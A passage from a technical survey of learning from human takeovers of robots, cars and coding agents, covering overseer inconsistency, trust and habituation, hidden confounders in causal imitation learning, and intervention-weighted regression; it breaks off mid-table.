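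The novices' early takeovers weren't especially useful. Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each waypoint to measure how much of the tunnel the robot would explore. The robot did not cover a significantly larger area after novices stepped in than it did alone, but it did after takeovers by the other two groups. Novices also placed their waypoints less well, so timing doesn't fully explain the result. A learner that treats every novice takeover as a sign of failure will still probably penalise some behaviour that needed no correction.

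Differences also appear when people control a robot. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with varying experience each supervised an arm learning to hang a mug, in three rounds of 25 runs. In the first round, they controlled the arm for 16.1, 34.6 and 16.4 per cent of the time. This share depends on both how often an operator steps in and how long they keep control, so a strict operator and a slow one can have similar shares.

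Over all three rounds, the operators' shares were 11.8, 19.9 and 14.7 per cent. If the rounds were about equally long, the second operator's share averaged about 13 per cent over the last two, compared with 10 and 14 per cent for the other two operators. The large initial difference had nearly disappeared, though three people are too few to show that this usually happens.

Some takeovers have little to do with how the agent is performing. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, found that some drivers switch the automation off because they enjoy driving. A lower threshold doesn't describe these drivers well, because they may take over when the car has done nothing to prompt it.

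### The same person and the same recording

A person's threshold can also vary from one moment to the next. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 failed runs from 52 robot manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each recording five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second at 30 frames per second). For the second operator, 39 per cent differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13 per cent by more than 100 (3.3 seconds).

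These figures are only a rough guide to live supervision, because marking a recording takes less effort than taking the controls, and nothing breaks if the mark is late. By the second viewing, an operator also knows how the run will fail. Every recording showed a failure, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often the operators would have interrupted a run that was going to succeed.

GAINS, a learning method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to tolerate this inconsistency. The agent receives 10 for completing the task and −1 for a safety violation or for the step before a takeover. An ordinary critic, the network that estimates $Q$, learns the average return of each action. GAINS instead uses two critics that each learn 25 quantiles of the return. A quantile is the value that the return stays below in a given share of cases. GAINS also discards the highest estimates when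 it computes training targets, to guard against overestimating returns.

In the overtaking example, if A and B each supervise half of the attempts, the average value of overtaking is 0.2. An ordinary critic would therefore rate it above staying in lane, which is worth 0. A critic that learns the distribution can represent two separate outcomes, −0.3 under A and 0.7 under B, but it has no information that two different people produced them.

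GAINS then samples several actions from the policy and executes the one with the highest average over the lower quantiles (the worst 50 or 70 per cent of outcomes, depending on the task). With a cut-off of 50 per cent, overtaking scores −0.3, so the agent stays in lane. This caution favours the stricter overseer, which is sensible if A has noticed a real danger but makes the agent timid if A is a novice who steps in too soon. The policy is still trained towards a high average return, so the caution mainly affects which actions the agent tries.

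### What the GAINS experiments show

In the simulated tests, people decided when to take over, but trained expert policies supplied the corrective actions. On a long box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94 per cent of the time, 44 percentage points more often than RLIF, which Zhang and colleagues had also given the success reward. On two easier tasks, a method that imitates actions with high estimated value did about as well as GAINS. On real robots, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly on the plug task, perhaps because the operator's view was partly blocked and takeovers came late.

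These are good results, but they don't establish that GAINS did better because it handles inconsistent timing. When Zhang and colleagues removed the cautious choice of actions on the box task, success fell by 13.4 points and the agent committed more safety violations. A critic that learned only averages also did clearly worse. But success fell by 30.7 points when they removed a change to the loss function that lets the critic respond strongly to large surprises, such as the success reward of 10. That change would probably help even with a perfectly consistent overseer. The experiments also didn't vary the consistency of the takeovers, which would have tested the explanation directly.

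GAINS doesn't identify whose threshold produced which label, and Zhang and colleagues state that it doesn't estimate the distribution of delays. The width of the learned distribution reflects uncertainty about task success and safety violations as well as disagreement between overseers, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone. Early in training, for instance, pushing a box towards its goal could end in success, a takeover or a box outside the workspace, and the predicted returns varied widely.

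### Trust and a changing agent

An overseer's threshold can also drift in one direction. If A comes to trust the agent in the lane and starts to behave like B, takeovers fall from one per 22 steps to one per 33 without any improvement in the agent. With A's threshold unchanged, the agent's drift probability would have to fall from 10 to about 6.5 per cent to produce the same result. The lane log would distinguish the two cases because takeovers would start at offset 3 instead of offset 2 if the threshold had changed. Most real tasks have no single recorded number that measures how bad the situation was at takeover.

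Tests without an overseer can show whether the agent improved. *I3L* reports that, over four rounds on eight tasks, takeovers per run fell by 63 per cent while average success without help rose from 26 to 94 per cent. The agent clearly improved, but the operators may also have become more tolerant, and these figures don't show how much each change contributed to the fall in takeovers.

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) provides some evidence that trust affects takeover decisions. It fitted two models to people's decisions in three kinds of driving incident. The model that included trust fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −359 compared with −447, and it predicted fewer takeovers as trust rose. A few extra parameters would improve the fit by chance, but normally by much less than this.

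Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, separate changing trust from a fixed personal threshold. Their 16 participants drove in a simulator and could switch the automation on or off whenever they liked. They also reported their trust, their perceived risk of an accident and their mental workload at intersections. The model updates trust every second:

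$$T_{k+1} = aT_k + bd_k + m.$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, $a$ determines how much of the previous level persists, and $m$ allows a gradual trend. Risk and workload follow equations of the same form. Each driver has a personal threshold for each quantity and uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. The fitted values imply that, on average, construction zones reduced trust, while trust trended upward over the drive.

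For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model correctly reproduced who was in control more than 80 per cent of the time, though for three of those 13 it did so without ever predicting a change of control. For the seven drivers with the best overall fit, Jeevanandam and Jain then estimated the model from the first half of each drive and tested it on the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent for four of them and ranged from 36 to 67 per cent for the other three. For one driver, about five minutes of data were enough to predict all three later takeovers.

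The automation in this experiment made no errors, but the drivers didn't know that. A learner that treated their takeovers as signs of failure would have wrongly penalised the automation.

Patterns of trust may also differ between people. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan and Ayoub, 2023) sorts simulator drivers into believers, oscillators and disbelievers. The car requested the takeovers in this study, so the results are evidence about trust but not about when drivers choose to step in.

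### Habit and fatigue

People can intervene less because of habit or fatigue, as well as trust. Much of the recent evidence for this comes from coding agents, which write and run software for a user, and most of it concerns people approving an agent's work rather than taking control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many requests for permission. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping checks when short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or haste instead of growing trust.

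*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between reviewers' first and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

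Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than trust alone, because reviewers could have trusted the agents more and still inspected the code just as thoroughly. But better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and they did not measure code quality directly. Also, 28 per cent of reviewers became less approving, so a single correction for time would be wrong for many people.

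Experience can even increase the number of interventions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750. Yet interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

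Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise with experience. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run has to stop it midway. If so, the interruption rate can nearly double even though users trust the agent no less and it performs no worse. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop using the agent early.

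Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Neither trend is a simple measure of trust, because many interruptions weren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000, classified by Claude, people stopped the agent in 7 per cent of cases because they already had enough help, in another 7 per cent to take the next step themselves, and in 5 per cent to change what they had asked for. A learner that penalised every interruption would therefore sometimes penalise useful behaviour.

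### Correcting for the overseer

The simplest remedy is to reduce the variation. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of takeovers significantly affected how well training converged. It used one operator for all online training and a written procedure, under which the operator lets the robot explore after a severe deviation and demonstrates the whole task after five failed runs in a row. According to the paper, nobody can follow the procedure strictly. Using a single operator avoids disagreement between people, but the GAINS marks suggest that considerable variation remains within one person. The agent also learns that operator's standards, whatever they are.

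Another option is to estimate a separate threshold for each overseer. In MILE, a constant $c$ represents the effort of stepping in, and it could become $c_j$ for overseer $j$:

$$P_j(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \Phi\bigl(\Delta(s) - c_j\bigr),$$

where $\Delta(s)$ is the value gap that overseers expect. If A takes over in 84 per cent of cases in some situation and B in 31 per cent, the terms in brackets are 1 and −0.5, so B's threshold is 1.5 units higher. The calculation doesn't require knowing the gap, but it assumes that A and B see the same gap. It also needs situations in which both sometimes step in and sometimes don't. At offset 2 in the lane, A always takes over and B never does, so the log shows only that their thresholds differ by a lot.

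Using the same model for everyone but giving each person their own threshold seems reasonable, because all eight participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study tended to step in after slow progress. Jeevanandam and Jain tested personal thresholds against drivers' real decisions but did not train an agent with the results. Zhu and colleagues trained an agent using a model in which the overseer takes over once the accumulated error reaches a threshold $\alpha$.

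A more flexible method is to give the learner the overseer's identity as an input. It could then learn that A dislikes overtaking but tolerates high speed, which a single threshold can't express. In the pooling example, it would recover the separate rates of 10 per cent and zero. The method needs enough data from each person, and identity alone doesn't capture drift in a person's threshold. It can also mislead if A supervised only the early versions of the agent and B only the later ones, because the learner would attribute the agent's improvement to B's tolerance. Having both people supervise every version would avoid this. The method doesn't seem to have been tested on takeover data.

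Shared recordings could measure differences between overseers and drift within one overseer. Every overseer would mark when they would take over in the same recorded runs, before starting and again every few weeks. The agent in the recordings never changes, so a consistent shift in the marks would have to come from the person. If a person's marks typically vary by about one second, averaging over 25 recordings reduces the error to 0.2 seconds. The error in the difference between two people is then about 0.28 seconds, which is small enough to detect that one person is a full second slower, but not a tenth of a second slower.

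Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both used shared recordings to measure timing, but neither group used the measurements to correct training labels. Korkmaz and Bıyık showed participants three runs of the initial policy before they supervised it, which may have brought their expectations closer together. Marking a recording takes almost no effort, so measurements from recordings would probably underestimate how reluctant people are to take over live.

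Statistical models of annotator disagreement could combine several overseers' marks on the same steps. They estimate how often each person misses real faults and how often each objects to acceptable behaviour. Suppose 10 per cent of steps are bad. Overseer A catches 90 per cent of the bad steps and objects to 5 per cent of the good ones, while overseer B catches 50 per cent and objects to 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, a step is bad with probability 99 per cent when both object, 50 per cent when only A does and 37 per cent when only B does. The last figure is the lowest because A would probably have noticed a real fault.

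This approach also seems untested on takeovers, and it doesn't suit live logs. Once A takes over, B can't show what they would have done with the same run, so each live step usually has only one person's judgement. These models also treat each step as either good or bad and disagreement as error. But A and B may see the car's position equally well and accept different amounts of risk. A model that gives each person their own cut-off on a shared scale of severity fits that situation better, though the designer still has to choose which cut-off the agent should satisfy.

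## Overseers who act on information the agent cannot observe

A prompt, attentive and consistent overseer can still produce a misleading log. Suppose a car passes the same junction every day, and the agent's camera view there is always the same. On one visit in five, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, where the overseer can see them but the camera can't. The overseer takes over and brakes. On the other four, the overseer lets the agent drive on.

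After 1,000 visits, the log contains 200 corrective actions at this view, all of them "brake". A policy cloned from only the corrective actions brakes on every visit. A policy cloned from all the steps learns from 200 examples of braking and 800 of driving on, all with the same camera view. It brakes on a random fifth of visits, so it stops for only a fifth of the pedestrians.

| Policy | Visits with braking | Pedestrians it stops for | Needless stops |
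|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 200 | 200 of 200 | 0 |
| Cloned from corrective actions | 1,000 | 200 of 200 | 800 |
| Cloned from all steps | 200 | 40 of 200 | 160 |

More of the same data won't change these proportions. Adding ordinary demonstrations, as HG-DAgger does, only gives the policy another arbitrary braking rate. With 100 demonstrated visits (20 of them with braking) added to the 200 corrective actions, 220 of the 300 examples show braking, so the clone brakes on 73 per cent of visits.

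The best policy for an agent that can't see the pedestrian depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the pedestrian is there on a fifth of visits, a needless stop has a penalty of 1, and a collision has a penalty of 100. The average penalty per visit is then 0.8 for always braking, 20 for never braking, and about 16 for braking on a random fifth of visits. If the hidden object is an empty cardboard box and hitting it has a penalty of 2, the averages are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.48, so the agent should never brake. Cloning doesn't account for these penalties, so it finds the best policy only by chance.

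### One hidden factor, three effects

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The pedestrian is the start of three arrows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pedestrian} &\to \text{takeover} \to \text{executed action} \\
\text{pedestrian} &\to \text{overseer's action} \to \text{executed action} \\
\text{pedestrian} &\to \text{outcome} \leftarrow \text{executed action}
\end{aligned}$$

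If $u$ is the hidden factor, the mixture that moves the car becomes

$$\pi_{\text{executed}}(a \mid h_t, u) = g(h_t, u)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid h_t, u) + \bigl(1 - g(h_t, u)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s_t).$$

Both the gate and the overseer's action depend on $u$, and each dependence causes a different problem. Suppose a coin toss replaced the human gate and the overseer labelled every visit, as in DAgger. The labels would then be 20 per cent "brake" and 80 per cent "drive on", so the clone would no longer brake every time. It would still brake on the wrong visits, because the camera still couldn't see behind the van.

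The arrow from the pedestrian to the outcome misleads a learner that compares results. The log contains 800 visits on which the agent drove on without a collision, and 200 on which braking cost some time. Braking therefore looks like a pure loss, although an agent that drove on every time without an overseer would hit a pedestrian on one visit in five. (Importance weights, which a later section covers, can't correct this if they depend only on the camera view.)

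### When imitation can still work

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact condition for a single decision, where $X$ is the action, $Y$ is the outcome, and $Z$ is a set of variables that the agent can observe before acting. Imitation can match the expert's distribution of outcomes in every model that fits the causal diagram if and only if some $Z$ blocks all the paths between $X$ and $Y$ that remain after the arrows out of $X$ are removed. The agent achieves this match by copying the expert's action probabilities given $Z$.

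Two rules determine whether $Z$ blocks a path:

- If the path runs through a common cause, $Z$ blocks it by including that cause.
- If two arrows on the path meet at a common effect, the path is already blocked, and including that effect in $Z$ opens it.

At the junction, an open path runs from the action back through the takeover to the pedestrian and on to the outcome, and nothing in the camera view can block it. The takeover flag in the log does not help either, because the agent has no such flag when it drives alone. But a hidden factor prevents imitation only if it also affects the outcome by some route other than the action. If the overseer braked on a fifth of visits only to look at a shop window, and the window had no effect on the outcome of braking or driving on, a clone that braked on a random fifth of visits would produce the same outcomes.

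Zhang and colleagues' example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic, which show the positions and speeds of cars but not their tail lights. In a simplified version with two possible actions, a driver who sees the tail light of the car in front always earns a reward of 1. The clone can't see the light, and without it the driver's two actions look equally likely in every situation, so the clone chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average.

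The second rule means that extra observations can make imitation worse. In another version of the example, the light influences the driver and the car on the left, but not the reward. The weather influences the reward and that car's braking. A clone given only the speed of the car in front matches the driver's results. If the clone also uses the left car's braking, it conditions on a common effect of the light and the weather, which links the light to the reward through the weather. In a test on synthetic data, the distance between the imitator's distribution of rewards and the expert's was 0.0018 without the extra variable and 0.2937 with it.

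When no suitable $Z$ exists, imitation is sometimes still possible if the log contains a surrogate, an observed variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome. The learner then looks for a policy that reproduces the surrogate's distribution. At the junction, whether the car stopped is not a surrogate, because the effect of stopping depends on the pedestrian.

### Learning the hidden factor during the run

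An agent may be able to work out a hidden factor from what has happened so far. Suppose an overseer reads on a label that a box is heavy and lifts it slowly. The agent can't read the label, but it can sense the weight once the box leaves the table. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies problems like this, where the hidden factor stays fixed for a whole run. It compares off-policy imitation, which trains on recorded expert runs, with on-policy imitation, which also trains on runs the learner produced.

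The simplest test is a slot machine with five arms, one of which is correct in each run. The expert knows the correct arm and usually pulls it. The learner sees only the expert's pulls and a noisy signal after each one. The on-policy learner matched the expert after 2,000 pulls wherever the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert under some settings, but under others it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in only one run in five. A slight change in the noise could make it fail.

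The problem comes from Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, whose version has convenient numbers. The expert pulls the correct arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The correct arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 at random and gets nothing. It started with a probability of 20 per cent for each arm, and its new probability for arm 3 should be

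$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08.$$

A learner trained to predict expert runs treats its own pull as the expert's. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is correct, so the learner calculates

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33.$$

The failed pull has made the learner more confident in arm 3. Each further pull multiplies the odds in that arm's favour by six, and each failure divides them by only three. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, such a learner pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, although the arm gave a reward only five times.

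This also explains the sudden changes in Swamy and colleagues' results. The learner tries other arms only if the signal is reliable enough for failures to outweigh its misplaced trust in its own pulls, so a slight drop in reliability can stop it from switching. A less accurate expert also helps, because the learner then treats each pull as weaker evidence of which arm is right.

Swamy and colleagues also bound the average loss per step over a very long run:

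$$\text{on-policy: } \epsilon_\infty H, \qquad \text{off-policy: } \sum_t \epsilon_t.$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the learner's error at step $t$, $\epsilon_\infty$ is the error that remains after a long history, and $H$ is the most reward the expert can lose in recovering from one mistake. $H$ has the same role as $u$ in DAgger's bound. Suppose the error is 0.5 for the first ten steps, while the learner is still finding out about the hidden factor, and zero afterwards. The on-policy bound is then zero. The off-policy bound is 5, which guarantees nothing because the rewards limit the average loss to 2. Swamy and colleagues use a cliff example to prove that the off-policy bound can be tight. That example has no possibility of recovery and no hidden factor, so the slot machine is better evidence about hidden information.

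They also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert, a trained policy. The cloned policy performed worse on average when it was given the last five steps of history. History caused no sharp decline for DAgger and eventually improved its predictions of the expert's actions. On one of the robots, cloning used 25 expert runs, while DAgger used the same 25 and then 180 more that the expert had labelled. The extra labels may partly explain DAgger's advantage over cloning, but they can't explain why history made cloning worse, because the cloned policies with and without history had the same data.

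The junction meets neither condition for on-policy learning to work. The pedestrian's presence on one visit provides no information about the next, and the car can't undo a collision. Takeovers should be more useful for the heavy box, where they label runs that the agent began itself. But the expert in Swamy and colleagues' work labels every step, while an overseer labels only the steps of a takeover.

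### Why the log must record who acted

Ortega and colleagues call the slot-machine error self-delusion, because the learner treats its own action as evidence about the world. In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, so every opened box in the recordings contains a prize. A learner that picks a box at random and applies this pattern is certain it has won.

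The remedy is to treat the learner's own past actions as interventions, written $do(a)$. An intervention can have consequences, but the fact that it happened is not evidence about the hidden factor, whereas an expert's action is. A history that contains both kinds of action therefore has to distinguish them, and Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action and its intervened version as entirely different symbols. Their example of a mixed history is a conversation in which a person writes some of the words and a language model writes the rest.

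Mixed-control data have the same structure. Suppose the agent at the junction also brakes for no reason on 5 per cent of visits, and the overseer takes over only when the agent fails to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 visits, the overseer brakes 190 times and the agent 50 times.

| Who braked | Times | With a pedestrian | Share with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 190 | 190 | 100% |
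| Agent | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Either, if the log doesn't record which | 240 | 200 | 83% |

The last figure is wrong for both of them. An agent that learned this figure would brake at random, then infer that somebody was probably crossing and wait for them.

Recording who acted isn't enough if the agent learns to rely on the overseer. Suppose the road is icy on 20 per cent of drives, and the overseer takes over within the first minute on 90 per cent of those drives but never on dry roads. After a supervised minute without a takeover, the probability of ice is only 2.4 per cent. When the agent drives alone, nobody takes over whatever the conditions, so the probability is still 20 per cent. An agent that has learned to treat the absence of a takeover as evidence against ice would therefore be overconfident on every icy road it drives alone.

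Ortega and colleagues train a policy to interpret its own actions correctly by letting the agent act, asking the expert what they would have done, and scoring the agent's prediction of that answer. Takeover logs contain this information for some steps if they store the agent's proposed action alongside the corrective one, but they have no expert answer for autonomous steps. Recordings of complete expert runs can't supply the missing answers either. If the agent chooses a different action from the expert's, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a run with a different hidden factor. Ortega and colleagues call learning from such recordings an open problem.

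They add that self-delusion matters little when the observations already reveal the hidden factor, because the agent then has little to infer from its own actions.

### When the hidden factor changes

If engineers fit a new car with a thermal camera that can detect the pedestrian, the old logs will still lack this information. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study this case, where the hidden factor is missing from the expert data but the learner can later observe it.

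If pedestrians are as common now as when the old data were collected, the learner can infer the expert's rule. The expert braked on 20 per cent of visits and a pedestrian is present on 20 per cent, so a fixed rule that depends only on whether a pedestrian is present must be "brake when there is a pedestrian". But if the frequency of pedestrians may have changed by an unknown amount, "brake when there is no pedestrian" fits equally well, because pedestrians might have been present on 80 per cent of visits when the data were collected.

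Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when the hidden factor doesn't affect how the state changes and has at least as many values as there are actions, two policies fit the data equally well even though each is the best possible under one reward and the worst possible under another. By contrast, if the hidden factor affects how the state changes but not the reward, every policy that fits the data is optimal, provided the expert data include every value of the factor that can occur now.

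In a simulated recommender system, imitation worsened as the mix of users moved away from the mix in the expert data. When this mix was fully reversed, the learner ended with a catastrophic policy even though it succeeded by its own measure of imitation.

Access to rewards makes the data usable again. Tennenholtz and colleagues' method weights whole expert runs differently to find a mix that resembles the learner's current behaviour, and imitates those runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that the method converges to a near-optimal policy, but not that the expert data make it learn faster. In four simulated tasks in which a robot cares for a disabled person, adding expert data gave better results than reinforcement learning alone, even without the reweighting. Their experts were trained programs that acted throughout each run.

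The car without the thermal camera could at least learn from rewards whether it is better to brake every time or never, but it couldn't learn from them to brake only for pedestrians.

### Noise that neither of them sees

Some hidden factors affect the expert's recorded actions without the expert knowing. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car to the right and drags the steering wheel to the right as well. The recording then pairs a position too far right with steering to the right, and a clone may learn to steer further off course. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* separates this kind of noise, $u^\varepsilon$, from information that the expert does use, $u^o$:

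$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t.$$

Its method uses an instrumental variable, something that helps predict the cause under study, is unrelated to the hidden noise, and affects the result only through that cause. If gusts $k$ or more steps apart are independent, the history up to step $t-k$ can serve as the instrument. It helps predict where the car is now but is unrelated to the current gust. The policy $\pi_h$ should then satisfy

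$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\bigr] = 0.$$

The method has two stages:

1. Train a model to predict the current history and action from the history $k$ steps earlier.
2. Generate histories and actions with this model, and train the policy on them instead of on the recorded pairs.

The policy still receives a history, so it can also infer something about $u^o$. In a simulated ticket-pricing task, the noise was costs the expert didn't know, and the useful information was seasonal demand, which only the expert knew. The method came closest to the expert, while cloning did about as badly as a random policy, whether or not it used history. An earlier instrumental method removed the noise but did not account for the demand, and its results fell between those of cloning and the new method. The new method also did best on three simulated robots.

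Its bound on the loss over $T$ steps is $T^2(c\varepsilon\nu + 2\delta)$. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the noise disturbs the run, $\varepsilon$ is the training error, and $\nu$ measures how weak the instrument is and rises with $k$. With $k = 20$ in the pricing task, the new method did little better than the earlier one. $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's information can't be inferred from the history, and more data can't reduce it. At the junction, the agent can't infer anything about the pedestrian from the history.

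The method also requires noise that adds to the expert's action, but a gate replaces one action with another. Using only the corrective actions doesn't avoid the problem, because if strong gusts to the right prompt most takeovers, the noise in those actions no longer averages to zero.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is a sensor that detects the hidden factor, but its benefit depends on how the agent learns. Suppose a sensor at the junction detects 90 per cent of pedestrians and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of visits without a pedestrian. A policy cloned from all the steps would brake on 82 per cent of visits with an alarm and 2.6 per cent of those without one, matching how often the overseer braked in each case. It would stop for 74 per cent of pedestrians, while a rule of braking at every alarm would stop for 90 per cent. A policy cloned from only the corrective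 actions would still brake on every visit, because it has no examples of driving on.

Overseers could also give a reason for each takeover. Ortega and colleagues conclude that imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions, although they didn't test asking for them. Zhu and colleagues asked overseers how severe each situation was, so asking about the cause also seems feasible. Answering would take the overseer time, and engineers would need to use the answers carefully. If they deleted every takeover whose reason didn't show on camera, the only action left in the data for the junction would be "drive on". The answers would be more useful for deciding which sensor to add, or where the agent should always slow down.

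Random requests for the overseer to take control could serve as an instrument, because they are unrelated to whether a pedestrian is present. They would add the missing examples of driving on. But the overseer would still take over whenever somebody was crossing, so the log would contain no visits in which the agent drove on with a pedestrian in the way.

When the learner can't remove the confounding, it may be able to limit its effect. Even without assumptions, the junction log shows that an agent that always drove on would have had a collision on at most 20 per cent of visits, since the other 80 per cent went well. For the car with the thermal camera, Tennenholtz and colleagues limit how much the frequency of the hidden factor can have changed. If $\rho_{\text{log}}$ is its frequency in the data and $\rho_{\text{now}}$ its frequency today, they assume that

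$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\rho_{\text{now}}/(1-\rho_{\text{now}})}{\rho_{\text{log}}/(1-\rho_{\text{log}})} \le \Gamma.$$

With $\Gamma = 1$, pedestrians are present as often now as they were in the old data. The policy "brake when there is nobody" fits the old data only if pedestrians were present on 80 per cent of visits, compared with 20 per cent now. The odds would then differ by a factor of 16, so any $\Gamma$ below 16 excludes this policy.

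The general theorem is much looser. It allows every policy whose frequencies of states and actions, under today's conditions, are within $\Gamma - 1$ of those in the data. At the junction, the reversed policy would now brake on 80 per cent of visits, compared with 20 per cent in the log, so the theorem excludes it only if $\Gamma$ is at most 1.6. If $\Gamma$ is above 2, the theorem excludes no policies. Someone also has to choose $\Gamma$, because the log does not record how common pedestrians were.

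### Gates that depend on hidden information

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes causal imitation methods that can query an expert during training from those that have only a fixed set of demonstrations. Takeover data fit neither description well because the overseer is present throughout but chooses which steps to label. The causal results in this section concern experts who act for the whole run or label every step, and none of these results models the overseer's choice of when to take over.

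The gate models described earlier (RLIF, MILE and the progress model) have the opposite limitation. They make the takeover depend on the state, and as written they include nothing that only the overseer can see. At the junction, with $c = 0.5$, MILE's formula converts a takeover rate of 20 per cent into an expected value gap of −0.34, so the agent's action appears to be slightly better than the overseer's. In reality, the overseer's action is much better on a fifth of visits, and the agent's is better on the rest.

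One could add a hidden factor to such a model, but the takeover rate alone wouldn't identify it. An overseer who takes over at random on 20 per cent of visits produces the same rate as one who always reacts to a pedestrian. Having two overseers watch the same visits from the driver's seat would help distinguish these cases. If both react to pedestrians, they will both want to take over on 20 per cent of visits, but if each acts at random, they will both want to take over on only about 4 per cent. An easier check is to show people the recordings from the agent's camera and ask when they would take over. If they can no longer choose the right visits, the camera is probably missing something that the overseer used.

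## Reweighting imitation learning on mixed human and agent data

Many methods train on mixed-control data by behaviour cloning and change only how much each step counts. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and $w$ is the weight of a step, they look for the policy that minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[w \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

Giving a step a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times in the training data, and giving it a weight of 0 has the same effect as removing it. Plain cloning gives every step a weight of 1, while HG-DAgger gives autonomous steps a weight of 0. Class balancing raises the weight of corrective steps until their total weight equals that of the autonomous steps.

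### Three choices of weight in the lane

An average cycle under overseer A has 20 autonomous steps and 2 corrective actions. Ten of the autonomous steps and one of the corrective actions are at offset 1. At that offset, a learner that counts actions separately at each offset and weights them equally steers back on one step in 11. If it trains only on corrective actions, it always steers back. Balancing the two classes requires a weight of 10 on each corrective action. The corrective action at offset 1 then counts as much as the ten autonomous steps there, so the learner steers back half the time.

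| Weights | Drifts outward at the centre | Steers back at offset 1 | Time at the centre when driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps equal | 10% | 9% | 45% |
| Corrective actions only | no data | 100% | unknown |
| Classes balanced | 10% | 50% | 83% |

With equal weights, the clone spends 45 per cent of its time at the centre, just as the car did under supervision, because it has learned the mixture of the agent's and overseer's actions. Balancing makes it recover faster, but it still drifts outward on 10 per cent of steps at the centre, because every recorded step there is autonomous and so has the same weight. Training only on the corrective actions would leave no labels for the centre.

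### Intervention Weighted Regression

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, proposed class balancing, which they called Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). They keep the autonomous steps because a policy trained without them may behave quite differently from the one the overseer watched, and could then reach new states and make mistakes that nobody has corrected. They give corrective actions more weight because people tend to take over at bottlenecks, the parts of a task that need a precise sequence of actions.

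They also derive IWR from an optimisation in which the overseer and the learner take turns. Let $q$ be the distribution of runs in the dataset, $p_\pi$ the distribution the agent would produce alone, and $R(\tau)$ the return of a run $\tau$. With the policy fixed, the overseer chooses takeovers to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln R(\tau)] - D_{\text{KL}}[q \,\|\, p_\pi].$$

The learner then fits a new policy to $q$ by cloning. The second term penalises data that depart from the agent's own runs, which is a reason to keep the autonomous steps. But the derivation assumes that people choose their takeovers this way, and it doesn't imply equal weight for the two classes. Mandlekar and colleagues chose equal weight because it worked well across datasets without tuning.

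In their experiments, people watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and took control by moving a smartphone. One operator supervised the arm as it tried to thread a rod through a ring, and three supervised it as it tried to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and completed three rounds with each takeover method. A round ended when the number of corrective steps reached about a third of the number in the initial demonstrations.

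| Method | Threading: success | Coffee machine: success |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
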